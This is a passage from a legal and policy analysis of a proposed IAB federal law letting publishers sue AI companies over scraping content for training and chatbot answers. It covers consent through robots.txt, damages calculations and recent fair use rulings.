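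The draft is less clear about who could bring a claim. Section 3(b) lets "a person" sue, without specifying that the content must be theirs. Section 3(c), which triples damages in some cases, makes the company liable to "the owner of the covered content". The defence in section 3(d) refers to "a person whose covered content" the company used.

A publisher usually owns the copyright in articles by its staff reporters, but a freelancer may not hand it over. For example, a travel writer might keep the copyright in an article and license it to a magazine. If an AI company's bot takes the article from the magazine's site and a chatbot summarises it, the magazine loses visits and the writer may lose a licence fee.

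A writer who owns an article and the magazine that publishes it could probably both sue under section 3(b), which mentions profits lost when traffic goes elsewhere and so seems intended to cover the magazine. Only the writer, as owner of the content, could claim triple damages. The draft has no rule for dividing the money between them or for protecting the AI company from having to pay twice for the same article.

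The draft also leaves unclear whose permission the company needs. One part of the consent rule refers to the person whose content it is, but another allows consent through terms that the website provides. The magazine might therefore be able to let an AI company use the article without asking the writer, who would then have no claim under this law.

### How a publisher could give consent

The draft sets out two ways to get "express, prior consent". One, taken almost word for word from S. 2367, requires the owner to perform a clear, affirmative act before the company uses the content, and to agree to that specific use. A signed licence that allows training would count as consent to training, but not to summaries unless it mentioned them.

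The IAB added the other route itself, and it suits the web better. A company has consent if it "accepts and complies with" licensing or access terms that the site makes available. For example, the draft says a site could put its terms in a file such as robots.txt, written in XML, a format that software can read. A bot could find and follow the terms without any person negotiating.

Such a system already exists. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a licence file that robots.txt can point to. Its editors include employees of Condé Nast, Ziff Davis and Yahoo. A publisher can set separate rules for search, training and feeding pages into AI answers. It can ask for payment each time a bot fetches a page, or let AI companies use an article for free if they credit and link to it.

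Under the IAB draft, a company that took pages on these terms and then failed to pay would not have consent, because it had not complied with the terms. The publisher could sue under the new law as well as for breach of contract.

The draft requires consent in advance but has no rule on withdrawing it, which could cause disputes over timing. RSL normally lets a company rely on a licence file for up to 30 days before checking it again. If a publisher changed its file to withdraw permission on the 5th of the month and a bot came back on the 20th, the company could claim to have followed the standard, and the publisher could reply that permission had ended.

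Section 3(e) would invalidate consent obtained through coercion or deception, as in S. 2367. It would also invalidate consent that a company demands as a condition of using its product, if the AI use goes beyond what the product reasonably needs. In a privacy bill, the second rule protects someone who must agree to AI training to use a photo app. For publishers, the obvious case is a search engine that lists only sites that accept AI summaries.

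The IAB added a rule against consent through "a general terms of service or terms of use". National Law Review had noted that S. 2367 leaves open whether people can consent through terms merely linked on a page. The IAB tried to settle that question, but its draft contradicts itself. The definition of consent rejects general terms that do not *specifically* allow the AI use, which implies that terms specifically allowing it would be enough. Section 3(e) has no such exception. If a publisher's terms of use said that anyone may train AI on its articles, that permission would satisfy the definition but might still be invalid under Section 3(e).

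The draft also leaves unclear who would have to prove consent. Section 3(a) makes lack of consent part of the publisher's claim, while section 3(d) makes consent a defence that the company must establish. S. 2367 has the same overlap. Putting the burden on the company makes more sense, because a company can produce a licence more easily than a publisher can prove that none exists.

### One recipe and three robots.txt files

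Suppose a cooking site publishes a recipe for pizza dough. After the law takes effect, someone asks an AI assistant how long the dough should rest. The assistant's bot fetches the recipe, and the assistant replies that the dough needs 48 hours in the fridge. The user never visits the site. Does the AI company owe the site anything?

The site must first show that its page is covered content, and recipes get little protection. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright*, copyright does not cover a list of ingredients or a simple set of directions. The office would refuse to register, for example, a Caesar dressing recipe with eleven ingredients and three brief instructions. If the pizza page contains only ingredients and simple directions, the site has no claim, even if it loses many readers.

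Suppose the page also has photographs and a few paragraphs on why slow fermentation improves the crust. Copyright can protect those, but the assistant's answer contains only the resting time, which anyone may repeat. The site could argue that the bot took the whole page and that the draft covers any AI output made "using any covered content". The AI company could reply that it used only the unprotected part.

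The draft doesn't resolve this issue, which matters for any site that answers practical questions because copyright does not protect much of the information its readers want. The rest of the example assumes that the site wins this point.

**If robots.txt forbids all bots**, the site has a strong case because it has not consented, the bot has ignored its instructions, and the answer has replaced a visit. The AI company would be liable and could also owe triple damages for disobeying the file. OpenAI's position that robots.txt may not apply when a user asks for a page would probably not help, because the draft's definition of "bot" includes retrieval applications and makes no exception for user requests.

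This would be a major change from current law. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher argued that ignoring robots.txt amounted to breaking a digital lock. A federal judge in New York ruled in December 2025 that the file does not control access to a site any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding* points out that the ruling concerned only that claim, and that whether the file binds anyone under other laws is still unsettled. The IAB released its draft seven weeks after the ruling.

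Under the draft, ignoring a site's robots.txt file would increase the damages a company owes only if the company is already liable under section 3(a). A company whose bot ignored the file to check whether a site was online would owe nothing.

**If robots.txt allows all bots**, the result is much less certain. The AI company would argue that writing "allow" was a clear, affirmative act by the publisher, and that its bot complied with the only access terms it found. The publisher would reply that it was letting bots fetch its pages, probably so that search engines could list them, and had never agreed to the pages being used in AI answers.

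The site has the better argument, because consent must be specific and unambiguous, and a plain "allow" does not mention AI. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the technical standard for these files, also states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization." Still, the draft names robots.txt as a place where a site can set its terms, so a judge could reasonably decide that a company may rely on what the file permits. If the site won, it could not claim triple damages for disobedience, because the bot had followed the file.

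A more precise file would avoid the dispute. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the web's technical standards, has been working on common terms for AI use, but its members failed to agree on an earlier version. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists a draft vocabulary from April 2026. In the meantime, publishers can use RSL. An RSL licence that allowed AI answers would probably give the company the consent it needs.

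**If a site has no robots.txt file**, the technical standard allows a bot to fetch anything on it. The IAB draft would still make the company liable, because silence cannot be a clear, affirmative act and the site has offered no terms for the company to accept. The company would again not owe triple damages for disobeying the file.

Courts applying current copyright law have sometimes treated a failure to opt out as permission. *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI* (Pomerantz, 2025) describes *Field v. Google*, a 2006 decision that a blogger had given Google an implied licence to show stored copies of his pages because he knew how to stop it and chose not to. Another court ruled the same way in *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), where the author had not used robots.txt.

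A third court refused to go that far in *Associated Press v. Meltwater*. Meltwater, a media monitoring service, had copied excerpts from news articles and argued that the Associated Press could have blocked its bots. The court held that an implied licence requires some sign that both sides intended one. Pomerantz argues that, as tools for opting out of AI training spread, courts may come to treat a failure to use them as permission, which the IAB draft would rule out.

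AI companies would then need permission from every site they used, including millions whose owners have never thought about it. The judge in *Field* considered it impractical for Google to contact each site owner, and that objection applies here too. Machine-readable terms would make the task easier, but only for sites that publish them. A small site that wanted to appear in AI answers might be left out because it had no file granting permission. Publishers that want payment would probably accept that drawback, since AI companies have little reason to negotiate for content they can use free when a publisher hasn't objected.

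### Exemptions and arbitration

The person who asked about pizza dough would not be liable, because Section 4(d) exempts "individual users" who follow the AI product's terms of use. Without that exemption, the person might be liable for causing a third party to send a bot.

The draft doesn't clearly protect businesses that use chatbots. Its definition of "person" lists individuals separately from corporations, which suggests that a company is not an individual user. If an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a competitor's web page, the employee is probably safe, but the employer may not be. That could expose thousands of AI companies' ordinary customers to lawsuits, which the IAB probably didn't intend.

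Section 4(b) exempts non-commercial academic research if nobody makes money from it and the content is "anonymized". Anonymization makes sense for medical records or browsing histories, where it protects the people in the data, but removing names from a news article doesn't benefit its publisher. A researcher testing how accurately chatbots report on Congress would have to remove the politicians' names.

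S. 2367 has no research exemption, so the IAB did not copy this clause from it. The anonymization condition still resembles privacy law, and it may reflect the same habit of treating articles as personal data. The draft doesn't explain whether "anonymized" means removing the author's name, the publisher's name or every name. This matters more if the ground about a site's terms covers scraping without AI, because a researcher who only counted words in news articles could then need the exemption too.

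Section 4(c) makes arbitration clauses unenforceable if they prevent a lawsuit under the law. Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. S. 2367 has a similar rule, with two provisions that the IAB draft lacks. The rule covers only agreements made before a dispute arises, so both sides could still choose arbitration afterwards, and the bill lets judges decide whether the rule applies.

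S. 2367 also voids agreements that stop people from joining a class action, in which many claimants sue together. The IAB's draft leaves out that provision. A small publisher that had signed such an agreement could still sue, but only on its own, and a federal lawsuit could easily cost more than the publisher had lost.

### Models trained before the law

Under Section 5, the law would take effect 180 days after enactment. The draft has no rule for models trained before then, which would include every model on sale today.

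American courts generally presume that a new law does not create liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly provides for it. Companies would therefore probably not be liable for scraping and training that ended before the start date. A publisher could argue that section 3(a) also covers the "operation" of an AI system, and that a company still operates an old model every time someone uses it. But the claim depends on the company having sent a bot, and the bot would have visited before the law existed.

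A company might also use copies it scraped before the law took effect to train a new model afterward. The draft gives publishers some basis for a claim, because its definition of exploitation includes training, but the company could again reply that it had sent no bot since the law took effect.

The draft law would protect publishers more clearly against AI answers than against training. When an old model fetches a current article to answer a question, the bot's visit is new, so the law would apply.

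The 180-day delay could lead companies to collect as many pages as they can for training before the law takes effect, if they believe it won't cover earlier copies. Congress could remove that incentive by covering any training after the start date, regardless of when the company collected the pages.

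## How much would an AI company have to pay?

The draft sets no prices, so after an AI company had used a publisher's content, a federal court would have to decide what that content was worth. A mid-sized site could easily spend more on the case than the court awarded it.

### What a publisher could claim

Under section 3(b) of the IAB draft, a publisher could recover the reasonable value of its content (restitution) or its own lost profits, including those from lost traffic, whichever is greater. The AI company would also have to hand over any profits it made from the content (disgorgement) and pay the publisher's reasonable legal fees. A judge could also order the company to stop.

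Suppose a bot takes 50,000 articles from a site without permission, and a court values them at $2 each. Restitution comes to $100,000. AI answers that draw on the articles also reduce the site's traffic by three million visits. At $15 per thousand visits, the site loses $45,000 in ad income but saves $5,000 in hosting and other costs, so its lost profits are $40,000. The court awards the larger amount, $100,000, before any disgorgement or legal fees.

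Lost profits would exceed restitution in this example only if the site lost more than 7.5 million visits. Restitution would matter even more in a case about training, where a publisher may be unable to show that it lost any visits.

The court order could be worth more to a publisher than the money. An AI company can easily stop fetching a site's pages to answer questions, but it can't easily remove articles from a finished model. An order to stop using the articles might force the company to retrain the model or take it off the market, and a company facing that risk might settle for far more than $100,000. But American judges usually grant such orders only when money would not repair the harm, and a publisher that already sells licences to other AI companies would have trouble showing that money would not be enough.

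### When damages triple

Section 3(c) triples damages if the company, even through negligence, did not accurately disclose what its bot was and did, conflated a search bot with a scraping bot, or ignored robots.txt. A company that carelessly left an outdated description of its bot online would face the same multiplier as one that disguised its bot as a human reader.

In the hypothetical case, tripling raises the award from $100,000 to $300,000. Many publishers could probably ask for the tripled award, because TollBit found that AI bots often ignored robots.txt.

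The draft doesn't specify which sums to triple. Section 3(c) provides for "treble damages", but section 3(b) doesn't use the word "damages". In strict legal usage, damages compensate for a loss, while restitution and disgorgement take back a gain. An AI company could therefore argue that only lost profits should be tripled. Digiday similarly described the penalty as three times the losses the company caused. A publisher would argue that all the sums should be tripled.

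If the company in the example also made $130,000 in profit from the articles, the choice matters a great deal:

| What the court triples | Restitution or lost profits | Disgorgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profits only | $120,000 | $130,000 | $250,000 |
| The greater of restitution and lost profits | $300,000 | $130,000 | $430,000 |
| Everything | $300,000 | $390,000 | $690,000 |

The middle reading seems most likely. If restitution were not tripled, the penalty would have almost no effect in training cases, which the draft is clearly meant to cover.

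A similar gap appears when a company disobeys robots.txt for only part of a site. If the file barred bots from 10,000 of the 50,000 articles, a court might triple the value of only those articles, for a total of $140,000.

The totals in the table may also include the same gain twice. The company made $130,000 partly because it paid nothing for the articles. If it had bought a licence for $100,000, it would have kept only $30,000. A court that ordered it to pay $100,000 in restitution and hand over the full $130,000 would in effect charge it for the licence twice.

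The Copyright Act avoids this problem by letting an owner collect only the profits that the court has not already counted in damages. S. 2367, the Senate bill that the IAB adapted, also avoids it. Retail TouchPoints' *Training without consent is risky business* explains that the bill would award the greatest of actual damages, three times the profits, or $1,000, and would also allow punitive damages. The bill therefore specifies which sum to triple and doesn't add restitution to profits. The IAB draft would need a sentence on each point.

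### When copyright would pay more

Copyright law lets an owner collect statutory damages instead, without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Currier (2026) quotes a lawyer's article that gives the range for wilful infringement as $30,000 to $150,000.

To qualify, an owner generally must have registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. An owner that registers later can still sue, but can recover only its actual losses and the infringer's profits, not its legal fees. Nieman Lab reported in 2024 that most digital news publishers had not registered their archives, often because of the cost and effort. The Copyright Office now lets news websites register a month of updates together, which helps with new articles but not with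 old ones that AI companies have already copied.

The award also depends on how a court counts works. Copyright law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue can be a compilation. Suppose the hypothetical site published its 50,000 articles in 100 monthly issues and registered everything in time:

| Legal basis | Award |
|---|---|
| IAB draft | $100,000 |
| IAB draft, tripled | $300,000 |
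| Copyright minimum, counted by issue | $75,000 |
| Copyright minimum, counted by article | $37.5 million |

The same question could be worth billions of dollars in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the *Times* is suing over 6,030,928 articles from 1928 to 2024, and the news publishers in the case want the judge to count each article separately. At the $750 minimum, the *Times*' articles would bring about $4.5 billion. If the court counted daily issues instead, the roughly 35,000 works would bring about $26 million. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) claims "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages".

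A publisher would get far more under copyright law than under the IAB draft if it had registered its articles in time, the court counted each article separately, and the AI company lost on fair use. If the company won on fair use, the publisher would get nothing under copyright law. The IAB draft would be most valuable to publishers that never registered their articles, which probably includes most small sites. A publisher with registered articles could bring claims under both laws, because the draft doesn't make publishers choose.

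### What is an article worth?

The draft refers to the "reasonable value of the covered content", which could mean the value of the article itself or the much lower price of a licence to use it. A court would more likely ask what a willing buyer would have paid for a licence, because the publisher still has its article after a bot copies it. A publisher might instead start from what the article cost to produce. PPC Land reports that the *Times* spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each.

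Recent licensing deals are the obvious evidence, but few of their prices are public. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. People Inc., a magazine publisher, says its deal gives Meta "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee. It said Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to its $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much Meta paid.

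A flat fee is hard to turn into a price per article. If News Corp published half a million articles a year and the fee covered only those, $50 million would come to $100 an article. If the fee also covered an archive of ten million older articles, the price would fall below $5.

Many deals also include things other than articles. Axios' agreement with OpenAI covers content and technology and focuses mostly on expanding Axios' local coverage, according to a disclosure in Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled a lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal, so part of what OpenAI got was an end to the case.

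AI licensing deals are also becoming less useful as evidence of what training is worth. Rob Kelly has logged 99 of them and found that they cover training less and less, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A fee for showing today's news in a chatbot is weak evidence of what a company should have paid to train on an archive.

Licences that pay by use may be a better guide for AI answers. Yahoo became the first customer for one such collective licence in November 2026. Payments under the licence depend on how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher, according to Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. A court could apply a similar rate to the number of answers that used a site's articles, if the AI company kept records of them.

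These prices come from a market in which AI companies may not legally need a licence. A company that expects to win on fair use will offer less, so prices would probably be higher if the IAB draft became law. A small site may still get less than these prices, because AI companies have mostly signed deals with large publishers whose names and archives they particularly want.

The other well-known benchmark is Anthropic's settlement with authors and book publishers, which a federal judge approved in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a total of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. If a typical book has 80,000 words and a typical article has 800, the same rate per word would be $30 an article. The hypothetical site would then receive $1.5 million in restitution instead of $100,000.

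That comparison is weak because Anthropic was settling claims over pirated copies, not paying a fee for training. It also faced statutory damages of at least $750 a book, and possibly much more, if it lost at trial. The $3,000 figure reflects that risk, and the IAB draft contains no comparable minimum.

### One site's share of a model's profits

Disgorgement is harder to calculate, because a model's profits don't come from any single site. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the company trained its models partly on a filtered version of the non-profit Common Crawl's index of billions of web pages. If a model learned from five billion pages and earned $1 billion in profit, dividing the profit equally among the pages would give a publisher $10,000 for 50,000 articles.

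Equal shares are easy to calculate but not very convincing. A model may learn more from a careful investigation than from a page of sports scores, and much of the profit comes from the company's engineers, computers and brand. If a court attributed half the profit to those, the site's share would fall to $5,000. An AI company that was losing money overall could argue that it had no profits to hand over.

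AI answers are easier to trace to their sources because the company's records may show which pages its system fetched for each one. If the company made half a cent of profit on each of three million answers that relied on the site, the total profit would be $15,000. But most answers draw on several sources, and the company would want to divide that amount among them.

To recover an infringer's profits under the Copyright Act, a copyright owner needs to prove only the revenue connected to the infringement. The infringer must then prove its costs and how much of the profit came from other sources. The IAB draft has no such rule, so a publisher might have to do the whole calculation itself using the AI company's accounts.

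### Proving the case

A publisher would have to prove that the AI company scraped its content before arguing about money. The *Times* case suggests this would be difficult even with a large legal budget.

OpenAI got some of its news articles from Common Crawl's copies rather than by sending its own bots to publishers' sites. PPC Land reports that the publishers say OpenAI also obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text for language research. A law that depends on who sent a bot would be hard to apply to either source.

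AI answers can be just as hard to trace. OpenAI says that in more than 96% of the cases where publishers accuse ChatGPT's browsing feature of copying them, the feature used only short extracts from Microsoft's Bing search engine and never contacted the publisher's site. Microsoft's bot collected those extracts, so the publisher's traffic records would contain no sign of OpenAI.

Proving that articles ended up in training data takes still more work. The *Times* and fellow plaintiff the Daily News group are asking for immediate judgment only on articles that closely match copies in the defendants' data. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a 16-word sequence. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found 6.3 million of the case's 10.8 million works in its training data.

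The AI company holds most of the evidence. A judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since accused OpenAI of deleting chat records and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their articles. A small site could not have pursued these allegations.

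A publisher that wanted lost profits instead of restitution would also have to prove that the AI company caused its losses. The economist Avi Goldfarb, whom OpenAI hired for its defense, compared people's visits to the publishers' sites before and after they began using ChatGPT and found no effect. Two of the smaller publishers, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, had too few readers in the data for that method, so he studied their overall traffic and again found no effect. The publishers' experts dispute his analysis. A small blog would face the same lack of data and would probably have no economist to dispute such findings.

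In current copyright cases, publishers argue that because fair use is a defence, the AI company must prove its use did not harm their market. Under the IAB draft, the publisher would have to prove its lost profits. Restitution is therefore the safer claim, because the publisher would have to show what its content was worth but not that it lost readers.

All of this takes time and money. The *Times* sued in December 2023, and the judge had still not decided the main questions by 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Axios reports that any trial would come in 2027. The *Times* spent $3.8 million on generative AI litigation in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a Japanese media trade site reported (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に*). That is more than 12 times the hypothetical site's tripled award of $300,000.

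A case under the IAB draft should cost less, because the two sides would not have to argue about fair use. They would still have to argue about bots, consent, value and profits.

### Could a small site use the law?

In the IAB statement, Cohen spoke for "small blogs" and the "long tail" of publishing, but his proposal would do little for a small site suing alone. At $2 per article, a blog with 2,000 articles would collect $4,000 in restitution, or $12,000 if tripled, which is too little to justify the cost of a federal lawsuit.

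The clause on legal fees helps somewhat. In most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers, but under the draft a losing AI company would pay the publisher's lawyers too. The clause doesn't give a winning AI company the same right against the publisher. A law firm might therefore take a strong case without charging the blog up front. But the firm would wait years for its money and get nothing if it lost. Even if it won, a judge might decide that a $2 million bill was not "reasonable" for a $12,000 award.

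Class actions are more promising. The draft doesn't mention them, but federal court rules already allow them. If 10,000 such blogs sued together, restitution would be $40 million, or $120 million if tripled, which is enough to interest a law firm. The Anthropic case shows that this can work, since authors and publishers claimed payment for about 91% of the books. Some people objected that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, but the judge rejected these objections, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

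Websites would be harder to group into a class action than books. The authors in the Anthropic case had similar claims about pirated copies, and statutory damages meant nobody had to work out what each book was worth. Blogs differ in their robots.txt files, their terms and the value of their content, and judges can refuse a class action when too many questions need separate answers. The best candidates would be sites that had all blocked the same bot and wanted only restitution at a standard price per article.

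Suing several AI companies at once may not save money either. Currier quotes a report that a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against Anthropic but split the claims against the other companies into five cases.

This weakens the deterrent that Hahn is relying on. Cohen also said the problem would be addressed only with "proper penalties", Axios reported. But suppose a licence costs $100,000 and a company that scrapes without one pays $300,000 if a publisher sues and wins. The company still saves money on average unless more than a third of publishers sue and win. Disgorgement and legal fees lower that threshold, but the chance of a small blog suing on its own is probably close to zero. A large publisher, or a class action that a court has allowed to proceed, is a much more credible threat.

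A minimum award would help small sites more than tripling does. At $100 an article, the blog could claim $200,000, enough that it could conceivably sue on its own. But a company that had scraped a billion pages could then owe $100 billion, so Congress would probably have to cap the total.

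## Why does the draft rest on unjust enrichment instead of copyright?

A publisher can already sue an AI company for copyright infringement, but the company will argue fair use and may win. The publisher could instead claim unjust enrichment under state law, but judges have been dismissing such claims because federal copyright law displaces them. The IAB draft avoids this problem by creating an unjust enrichment claim in federal law. Hahn, the IAB's general counsel, says fair use is not a defence to such a claim.

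### How judges decide fair use

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding whether a use is fair. Judges ask why the defendant copied the work, especially whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. They also consider whether the original is mainly factual or creative, how much of it the defendant took, and how the copying affects the market for it. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* explains that no single factor decides the outcome.

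Suppose an AI developer copies a newspaper's report on a flood to train a model. Two factors favour the developer, because teaching a model to write is a different purpose from telling people about a flood, and the report is mostly factual. The third favours the newspaper, because the developer copied the whole article. The last depends on whether the model takes readers or licence fees away from the newspaper.

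If a chatbot fetches the same report to tell someone which roads are closed, the copying serves a purpose much closer to the newspaper's own, and the reader may no longer visit the newspaper's site. Copying an article could therefore be fair use in training but not in an AI answer.

### The first appeals court ruling

The first US court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the AI company, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, concerned the legal research service Westlaw, whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in court decisions. Ross was building a rival search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from those decisions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and based many of the questions in them on headnotes.

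In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely left the dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross for a jury. He changed his mind in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), ruling that Ross's copying was not fair use. He decided the fair use factors on purpose and market harm for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit heard Ross's appeal on 11 June 2026 and upheld the ruling on 29 September. It was the first decision on AI training by a US appeals court. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the case was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied Westlaw's material to compete with it. Ross advertised against Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched.

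Ross argued that its users never saw the headnotes, because the system used them only in training. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), that made little difference. Both companies used headnotes to help people find the law, so the court considered Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could also have written its questions from about ten million court decisions that anyone may copy. It used headnotes because that was easier, which the court did not accept as a justification.

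Publishers can use this reasoning, but Ross's system was not generative and only returned passages from existing decisions. The court stressed this limit, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Interest groups disagree about the ruling. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to written work, calls the decision "a disservice to fair use".

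The ruling probably helps publishers more in disputes over AI answers than in disputes over training. A chatbot that summarises today's news competes with a newspaper for the same readers, much as Ross competed with Westlaw. A general-purpose model trained partly on newspapers has a purpose less similar to a newspaper's.

The decision binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and it may not be final. In November, Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

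### Two judges on books

The two California rulings of June 2025 both favoured the AI company on training, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup allowed the training but not the library of pirated books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounts. The writers who sued had not claimed that Anthropic's chatbot gave users copies of their books, but feared that it would help people write competing ones. Alsup compared this objection to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

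In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called that comparison "inapt", because one person with an AI model can produce countless competing works with little effort. He thought this kind of harm, known as market dilution, would often defeat a fair use defence. But the 13 authors suing Meta offered almost no evidence of it, so Meta won.

Publishers could use Chhabria's argument if they could show that AI-written articles were taking their readers, but the studies of Google's AI summaries don't show that.

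The judges in these cases also disagreed about lost licence fees. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Alsup held that copyright didn't entitle authors to that market, and Chhabria rejected the argument as circular. An owner loses a fee only if the copier needed a licence, and fair use is supposed to determine whether it did.

Neither California ruling settles whether AI training is fair use for other works or other companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each judge ruled on the evidence before him. The Copyright Office had similarly reported in May 2025 that some kinds of training may be fair use and others may not.

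### The New York case and the Justice Department

The most important pending decision for news publishers is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of lawsuits by authors and publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and had not ruled by 11 November. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that month that US courts had not settled the question either.

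OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles and do not reproduce them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 chats. The figure is evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles word for word, but a summary can replace a visit to the publisher's site without repeating any of the article's sentences.

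The publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor fetching them for answers is fair use. They also deny giving OpenAI an implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

In September the US Justice Department backed the AI companies in a statement of interest, a filing that gives a court the government's view in a case between other parties. The department called training fair use and warned against requiring AI companies to pay for licences. It told Judge Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

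Copyright owners reply that paid licensing already works. In its brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that "robust licensing markets" for AI training exist and that judges should count harm to those markets. Large publishers' deals support this to some extent, although they cover training less and less. The deals are weaker evidence that AI companies could license millions of small sites.

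Stein doesn't have to follow the department's view. Ross also cited the statement in its appeal, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit then ruled against Ross. But the statement is a bad sign for the IAB, which is asking Congress to create the kind of liability that the government told a judge to avoid.

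Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position, telling Stein that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. This seems the most convincing way to apply the four factors, because an answer built from a fetched article is much more likely than training to replace the article.

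If Stein agrees with Wikimedia, publishers will have a copyright claim against some AI answers, where their evidence of harm is strongest. The IAB draft would then matter most for training, where that evidence is weaker. If he finds that both training and answers are fair use, and higher courts agree, publishers would have no copyright claim for either, and the draft would matter much more.

### Why state law doesn't help

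Unjust enrichment is normally a claim under state law. Congress wanted one national copyright system, so section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state claims that meet two conditions. The claim must concern the kind of work that copyright covers, such as an article or a photograph, and it must assert a right equivalent to one that copyright already gives, such as the right to control copying.

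A state claim can survive if it requires proof of something that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. For example, a publisher can usually sue an AI company for breaking a promise to keep an unpublished article secret.

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and PCMag, claimed unjust enrichment against OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI had gained from training on its articles without paying. On 15 December 2025, Stein ruled that section 301 displaced the claim, because copyright covers articles and a long line of cases treats unjust enrichment as equivalent to a copyright claim. He dismissed it with prejudice, so Ziff Davis could not amend it and try again, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

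In an unjust enrichment claim, the publisher's complaint is still that someone copied its work without permission. The publisher also has to prove that the company gained, which a copyright owner doesn't, but almost anyone who copies an article gains something, if only by saving the price of a licence. Federal judges in California had already dismissed similar claims over AI training in lawsuits against GitHub and Stability AI in 2024.

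In the same ruling, Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. He added that even if the file were a digital lock, ignoring it would not count as breaking the lock, because that would require something like decrypting a scrambled file.

Ziff Davis then tried to add an allegation that OpenAI had found that obeying robots.txt hindered its work and had reconfigured its bot to ignore the file. Three days after his first ruling, Stein rejected the new version as futile. Even if the allegation was true, robots.txt still stopped only bots whose operators chose to obey it.

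Ziff Davis could still pursue its claims that OpenAI infringed its copyright and removed copyright notices from the publisher's articles. But the infringement claim faces a fair use defence, which the unjust enrichment claim might have avoided.

### How the IAB draft changes the result

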